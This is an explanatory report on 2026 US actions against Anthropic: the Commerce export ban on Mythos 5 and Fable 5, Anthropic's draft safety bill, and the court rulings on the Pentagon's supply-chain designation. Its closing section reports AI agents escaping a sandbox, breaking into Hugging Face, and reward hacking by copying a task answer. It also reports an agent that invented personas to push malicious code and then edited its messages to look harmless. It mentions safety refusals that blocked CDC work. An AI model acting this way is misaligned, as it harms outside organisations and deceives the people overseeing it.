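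The government lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the ban. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to add filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, which for a time also diverted some ordinary coding work to an older model. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint research.

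Lutnick said his department had re-evaluated the risk but did not say which change had led it to lift the licence requirement. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Under the executive order of 2 June, giving the government early access to a model was supposed to be voluntary, but Anthropic promised that access while its best public product was switched off.

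### How one letter could do this

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check whether their products are on it.

An "is informed" letter is much faster. The bureau writes privately to one company and tells it that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, with no draft rule or public comment. The bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the bureau can send them without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications.

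Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but they know of no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner in every country. The best explanation for the wide scope is that a Chinese intelligence officer could use an account opened in Canada, but the officer could also use one opened by an American, and the letter did not restrict Americans.

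The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide ban better because it is not limited to a list of countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

Both provisions are powers over exports, so the government also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. An export usually means sending an item out of the United States, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports" to foreigners inside the country. If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule exempts U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents.

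A deemed export happens only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. The legal case for much of the ban therefore depends on whether Anthropic releases technology each time one of its models answers a prompt.

### Is an answer an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to the model is probably not an export. Users type questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. When the bureau revised its definition of "release" in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not one.

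Cloud computing is the closest precedent. A customer abroad who runs software on an American company's servers receives the results but not the software. The bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated such access as outside export controls, and Mayer Brown's lawyers say companies have widely relied on them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters evidently thought the bureau lacked that power, but this doesn't settle the question, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

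The government could reply that AI models are different because of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. But the export regulations already deal with a similar problem. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. People mostly cannot read object code, but a skilled engineer can slowly work backwards from it to something like the source code. Even so, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that if the possibility of slow copying does not make object code a release, distillation should not make a model's answers one. This comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, the cloud opinions are the stronger precedent.

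Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department national security lawyer, offers a better argument for the government. He starts with the weights, which fit the law most easily because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a ban on sharing them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some it might need to repair the safeguards.

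He then considers the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 told someone abroad how to build one, its answer might count as controlled technology. The cloud opinions would be less of an obstacle here, because the user would receive the information. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions abroad might well need a licence, and it is hard to see why a model should be exempt.

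This theory supports a ban on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter banned the models entirely, even for spreadsheet help. The letter did not mention individual answers or identify the controlled items they might help people build. To justify a total ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from the rest. The legal question therefore depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

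The government could have used a public threshold, as De Mooy proposes for the NSA's reviews. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest the bureau could put models above a stated technical level in a temporary category on its published control list. A Biden administration rule added model weights to the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its products. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion lost access because it employs developers in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated it would also seek an injunction.

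Legion mainly argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, because no existing export category covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", a term from the Berman Amendment, which stops the government from using its emergency economic powers to block materials such as books and films from crossing borders. The comparison is natural because most of what Fable 5 produces is text.

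However, the Berman Amendment limits a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many American sanctions. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause. The nearest equivalent in the export regulations is an exception for published software. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests Anthropic might have been able to use it. But although anyone could use Fable 5, users couldn't download it, and a court would have had to decide whether that counts as publication.

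No court got that far, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was really about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so it never had to defend its theory, which it can still use against another company. Kessler told the House committee that AI developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

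### What speed bought, and what it cost

Months of public comment on a new rule would be too slow if someone discovered that a public model could be made to produce serious cyberattacks. Lutnick's letter took the models offline in a single evening. Officials may also have tried a gentler approach first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

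But defenders lost the models too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had directed US agencies to prevent companies from switching off AI systems that agency personnel depended on. The Commerce Department then made Anthropic cut off allies who depended on its models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation that relies on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

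William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment encouraged foreign buyers to look elsewhere and foreign companies to build their own. But he thinks uncontrolled access to powerful AI is dangerous, and he doubts that any repair to a model's safeguards will be permanent.

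The lack of review is harder to defend than the speed. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable" instrument the administration had. The government could have acted just as quickly and still given Anthropic written reasons that night, a hearing within days and an expiry date for the ban. Instead, the requirement applied "until further notice", according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. When a Republican asked a similar question, Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

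### Anthropic's own proposal

Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this power two days before the letter arrived, and also for protection against political favouritism. On 16 October, Politico revealed a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress.

Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would require independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and regularly examine AI companies and their frontier models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. It would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping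 its developer's control posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The government would probably have failed this test on the evidence made public in June, which was a few minor, known software flaws and did not amount to an imminent billion-dollar attack. If Sacks was right about the cyber weapon, officials might have had a case, but they would have had to prove it to a judge.

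Critics thought the test far too demanding. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people, and that the list of risks leaves out fraud. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who objected that the department would have to show that nothing short of a suspension would work. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law, partly because it would also stop states from suspending models.

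The evaluators were another weak point. The government would not license them, and AI companies could choose and pay their own as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome inspections. That matters more than it might in an ordinary audit because the government would rely heavily on evaluators to learn of a danger inside a company.

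Bullock still called the bill "pretty reasonable" and gave the best argument for its high bar, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse an emergency power to shut down its models. After June, Anthropic had good reason to worry about that. Sacks, by contrast, said the bill's definition of a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

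Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded on 18 October. He said the company had taken the damage thresholds from California's AI safety law but that it was probably time to reconsider them, and he promised to rewrite the section on state laws. He defended going to court, saying the power to halt a model is open to abuse. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

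Bullock and Calvin compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House in July. That bill lets the commerce secretary suspend a model first and justify the decision afterwards. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must defend the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. PolicyRisk adds that a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days and that a final one would generally last up to 90 days, though the secretary could renew it. The bill keeps most of the June letter's speed and adds much of the review the letter lacked. It also relies more on the secretary's judgment than Anthropic's draft does, since a company could lose weeks of business before winning its case.

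Neither bill would clearly prevent another letter like Lutnick's. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls. The draft would bar agencies other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but the Commerce Department sent the letter. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and a future secretary could give the same reason.

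## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a security risk

In March 2026, three months before the export ban, the Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier's products from the work covered by the finding. No court ruled on the export ban, but two federal courts have examined the Pentagon's reasons for the designation and reached opposite results.

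### Two refusals and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin and based mostly on undisputed facts, recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes autonomous warfare as the use of a system that identifies a target, decides that it may attack and launches the weapon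 by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the use of its AI model, Claude, and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned surveillance and killing without human supervision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The demand did not apply to Anthropic alone. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

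A military operation increased the distrust. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified it as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and main negotiator, said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

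On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Lin thought these threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential. They are partly compatible, since a country may depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts. But an official who truly feared that a company would secretly sabotage its software would be unwise to force the company to keep supplying it.

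Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth followed with a post directing the Pentagon to designate the company a security risk. He added that no business working with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

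Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday 2 March. The next day Hegseth signed formal designations under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law usually called section 3252, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

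Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, review actions under the 2018 Act. Anthropic took its other claims to Lin's court in San Francisco.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered.

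Lin's first ground was the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest that its response would discourage speech. It argued that the dispute concerned a contract and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been arguing in public about how far a government should go in using AI.

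The officials' own statements are the best evidence of their motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his risk assessment that the danger had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is a poor measure of whether its software is safe.

The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not shown this. The two restrictions had been in force throughout Anthropic's work for the Pentagon without raising a security concern, and officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the argument became public. The timing alone proves less than she suggests, since the contract dispute peaked in the same week as the public one. But the government's lawyers had weakened its case by saying they feared that Anthropic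 might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. By that reasoning, Anthropic would not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

Courts apply a more lenient First Amendment test to the government when it responds to speech as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this test did not apply because Hegseth had tried to control private companies' dealings with each other. She added that the government would have failed it anyway. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

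Her second ground was due process, the Fifth Amendment's requirement of fair procedure. Harm to a company's reputation alone does not trigger this protection, but Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for federal contracts. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court said the government must normally give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before it applies such a label. The government can skip these steps in an emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. Lin found no comparable urgency in Anthropic's case.

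Advance notice would have been useful, because Michael had misunderstood the technology. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before it replaces an old one. By the summer the government had dropped its claim about interference during an operation and was arguing instead that Anthropic might poison a future model.

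That fear is more plausible, because a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances that testers never try. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than anyone else's. The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Lin then considered the wording of section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously tamper with or otherwise subvert a national security system. In her view, these words describe covert attacks, not a company openly telling a customer what it will not allow. Congress wrote the law out of concern about malicious code and counterfeit parts. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She reasoned that the law would place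 almost no limit on the secretary if stubborn bargaining could make a supplier an adversary.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none, but the government produced no evidence that anyone had looked for them, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating with the company at the time, wrote it instead.

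Lin found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", which American administrative law forbids. Agencies must give their real reasons, and the evidence must support them. Michael had justified the decision one business day after Hegseth announced it, and officials later changed their account of the danger. The government tried to rely on a leaked message in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of "straight up lies", but the article that revealed it was dated 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Officials had meanwhile kept discussing the Mythos model with Anthropic. Press reports in the court record said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it.

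The ban on commercial dealings was the easiest part, since the government conceded that no law authorised it. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that a defence secretary's order, effective immediately, had consequences whether or not he had the power to issue it. Law firms were already advising military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Lin also found that nine departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had cut off Anthropic without legal authority.

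Anthropic did not win everything:

- It argued that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to order all agencies to stop using its products. Lin said it had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that he clearly lacked such power.
- It lost the claim about unauthorised sanctions against five agencies, among them NASA and the Commerce Department, because the evidence did not show that they had taken final decisions.
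- It lost every claim against several bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, because nothing showed that they had taken part.

Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and issued a permanent injunction against the measures. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block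 US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. On 25 September Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld the designation over the dissent of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee.

The main dispute was over the word "manipulate". The 2018 Act covers the danger that anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny, disrupt or manipulate how it works. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must mean something as hostile as the acts listed before it. Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which relays the company's later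 petition.

On that reading, training counts as manipulation. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. As a result, Claude will not perform some functions a user may want. Katsas therefore called the manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk.

The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was a contract term, and Lin had found that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means. But Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a weapon supported by Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the passage. Both findings can be true if Lin's applies to a model the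 Pentagon already has and Katsas's applies to the next one.

There is little evidence that Anthropic would secretly change a military model to get its way in an argument. The majority pointed out that restrictions in Claude had blocked government users more than once. Lin's ruling describes one such case from 2025, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that safety training can interfere with legitimate government work, which is a fair reason for caution, but it does not show that Anthropic would secretly alter a model.

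The majority did not think it needed to show that Anthropic had bad motives. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the Act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This makes practical sense, because if a missile defence system refuses to fire, the people under attack are in the same danger whether a spy or a conscientious engineer caused the refusal.

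The Act also requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic said an ordinary contract termination would have done less harm to its reputation. The judges replied that a termination citing the same security concerns would have been just as damaging, and noted that the company's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. According to National Law Review, they also accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break", because checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

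The 2018 Act normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before a decision, but an agency head can postpone both if there is "an urgent national security interest", which Hegseth had declared. Given that urgency, the majority held that prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards satisfied due process. It also treated any procedural failings as harmless because an earlier reply from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

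That last argument awkwardly implies that the more completely an official has prejudged a case, the less legal value a fair hearing has. Lin had rejected a similar argument about the other designation, quoting the D.C. Circuit's own statement in Hesai that it could not presume an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

The majority rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim because it concluded that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for its speech. Anthropic had called for AI regulation for years without being penalised, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published articles in favour of limits. This reasonably explains how the dispute began, but it explains less well why Michael counted press statements as a security risk.

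Henderson thought the majority had ignored the words around "manipulate", which in her view limited the Act to deceptive or subversive conduct. By the same principle, a sign that bans knives, guns and other objects from a courtroom does not ban handkerchiefs. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress meant a law against sabotage to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

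An article in National Law Review gives examples of how far the ruling could reach. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill might "deny" the government access, and a developer that sends out software updates can "manipulate" its program. The Act would still require the secretary to find the exclusion necessary to protect national security. But if courts defer heavily to the secretary on that question, a supplier's main defense would have been a narrower reading of the definition.

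On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Frazier (2026) agrees in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, saying the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. As Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The breadth of the ruling makes that claim hard to accept. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive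 branch in three major cases since 2018.

### How both rulings can stand

The two laws look almost identical, and both use the term "supply chain risk". The differences are in a few words.

| | Section 3252 (Judge Lin) | 2018 Act, section 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
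| What they do it to | A national security system | Covered information technology products |
| The effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require it beforehand | Required beforehand unless the need is urgent |

"Adversary" and "subvert" both suggest hostility, but "any person" includes friends, and "manipulate" can describe honest or dishonest acts. One judge can therefore find that Anthropic is not an adversary and has not subverted anything, while another finds that it is a person who manipulates its product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about section 3252.

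However, both laws include the phrase "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which supports Henderson more than the majority. If any deliberate change to a product counts as manipulation, Congress did not need to mention malicious changes separately. The majority's best answer is that Congress must have had a reason for writing "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the earlier law. Both arguments are reasonable, and the wording does not clearly settle the matter.

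The Constitution applies equally to both designations, so the statutory definitions cannot explain why the courts disagreed about it. They disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on private dealings, along with the insults that accompanied them. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work. An official can have a lawful reason for a narrow measure even if the reason for a sweeping measure announced the same week was unlawful. But the courts also drew different conclusions from the same dispute. Lin decided that Anthropic's public criticism had led to the punishment, while Katsas and Rao decided that its refusal to sign had led to the exclusion.

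Neither court can overrule the other, because appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against her March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude and forbid its contractors to use it on Pentagon work, but other agencies may buy it. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise military contractors to treat the exclusion as binding unless a court or agency changes it. Contractors may still use Claude for unrelated business, but the boundary is unclear. A contractor whose staff use it for payroll may not know whether this counts as part of a defence contract, and some may drop the product to be safe. The surviving designation could therefore have some of the effect of the commercial ban that the government did not try to defend.

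### Why not just buy from someone else?

The government argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that may limit its tools in the middle of a war, a principle that is hard to dispute. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, and filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Michael said Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two limits. If that is accurate, no commander could be expected to accept such an arrangement. Elected governments, unlike Anthropic's executives, also answer to voters for how they fight.

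Anthropic can reasonably reply that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's models. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

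The government answers that ending only its own contracts would leave Claude in products that other contractors supply. This is a real problem, because the Pentagon buys much of its software through large companies that build other companies' models into their systems, and it may not know everywhere Claude is running. It has a legitimate interest in keeping a component it considers unreliable out of a weapon, whoever installed it.

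Lin pointed out that ordinary rules also reach subcontractors. Once the government suspends or debars a company, excluding it from federal contracts, other contractors may not give it subcontracts worth more than $45,000. Off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt, and this exemption might have covered some versions of Claude, so the Pentagon's concern had some basis. But Michael did not mention subcontractors in his risk assessment, and the government raised the point only later, in court. Ordinary debarment also gives the contractor procedural protections. If Anthropic had received advance notice of Michael's reasons, it could have told him that it had no way to switch off Claude during a battle.

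## AI agents that acted without instructions, and the monitoring that followed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into several organisations' computers and tried to deceive strangers, although nobody had told them to target outsiders. Governments worried about losing control of AI now had real, documented cases. The incidents led to new US guidance on what operators should monitor, and to plans to make companies report such failures.

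### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, warned in mid-July that a breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. It switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work and ran them as many separate agents inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

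Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). They also got into other companies' services. On 19 July they broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

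OpenAI had several chances to stop this, according to its own technical report, which Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, and other journalists summarised:

- In late May an internal team noticed that agents were reaching the internet and leaving each other messages on a shared system for storing software.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about the messages. Staff on call decided that the test could continue.
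- In early July the agents used the storage system so heavily that it failed. OpenAI investigated and locked it down, but did not yet understand the scale of the problem.
- On 19 July OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to the break-in. It told Hugging Face the next day.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, reviewed the incident independently. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and that 700 had taken part in the attack.

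OpenAI also found that it might have taught the models some of this behaviour. During training, agents learned to probe their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and some earned rewards for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received credit for finishing the task. A company could train a model for public release in the same way.

OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning.

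### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

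In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent malicious files to strangers and left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

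The overall rate of 10 misbehaving runs in 122 combines very different models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run out of 35, and the other five models in none. The rate for Mythos 5 is itself uncertain because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not all independent.

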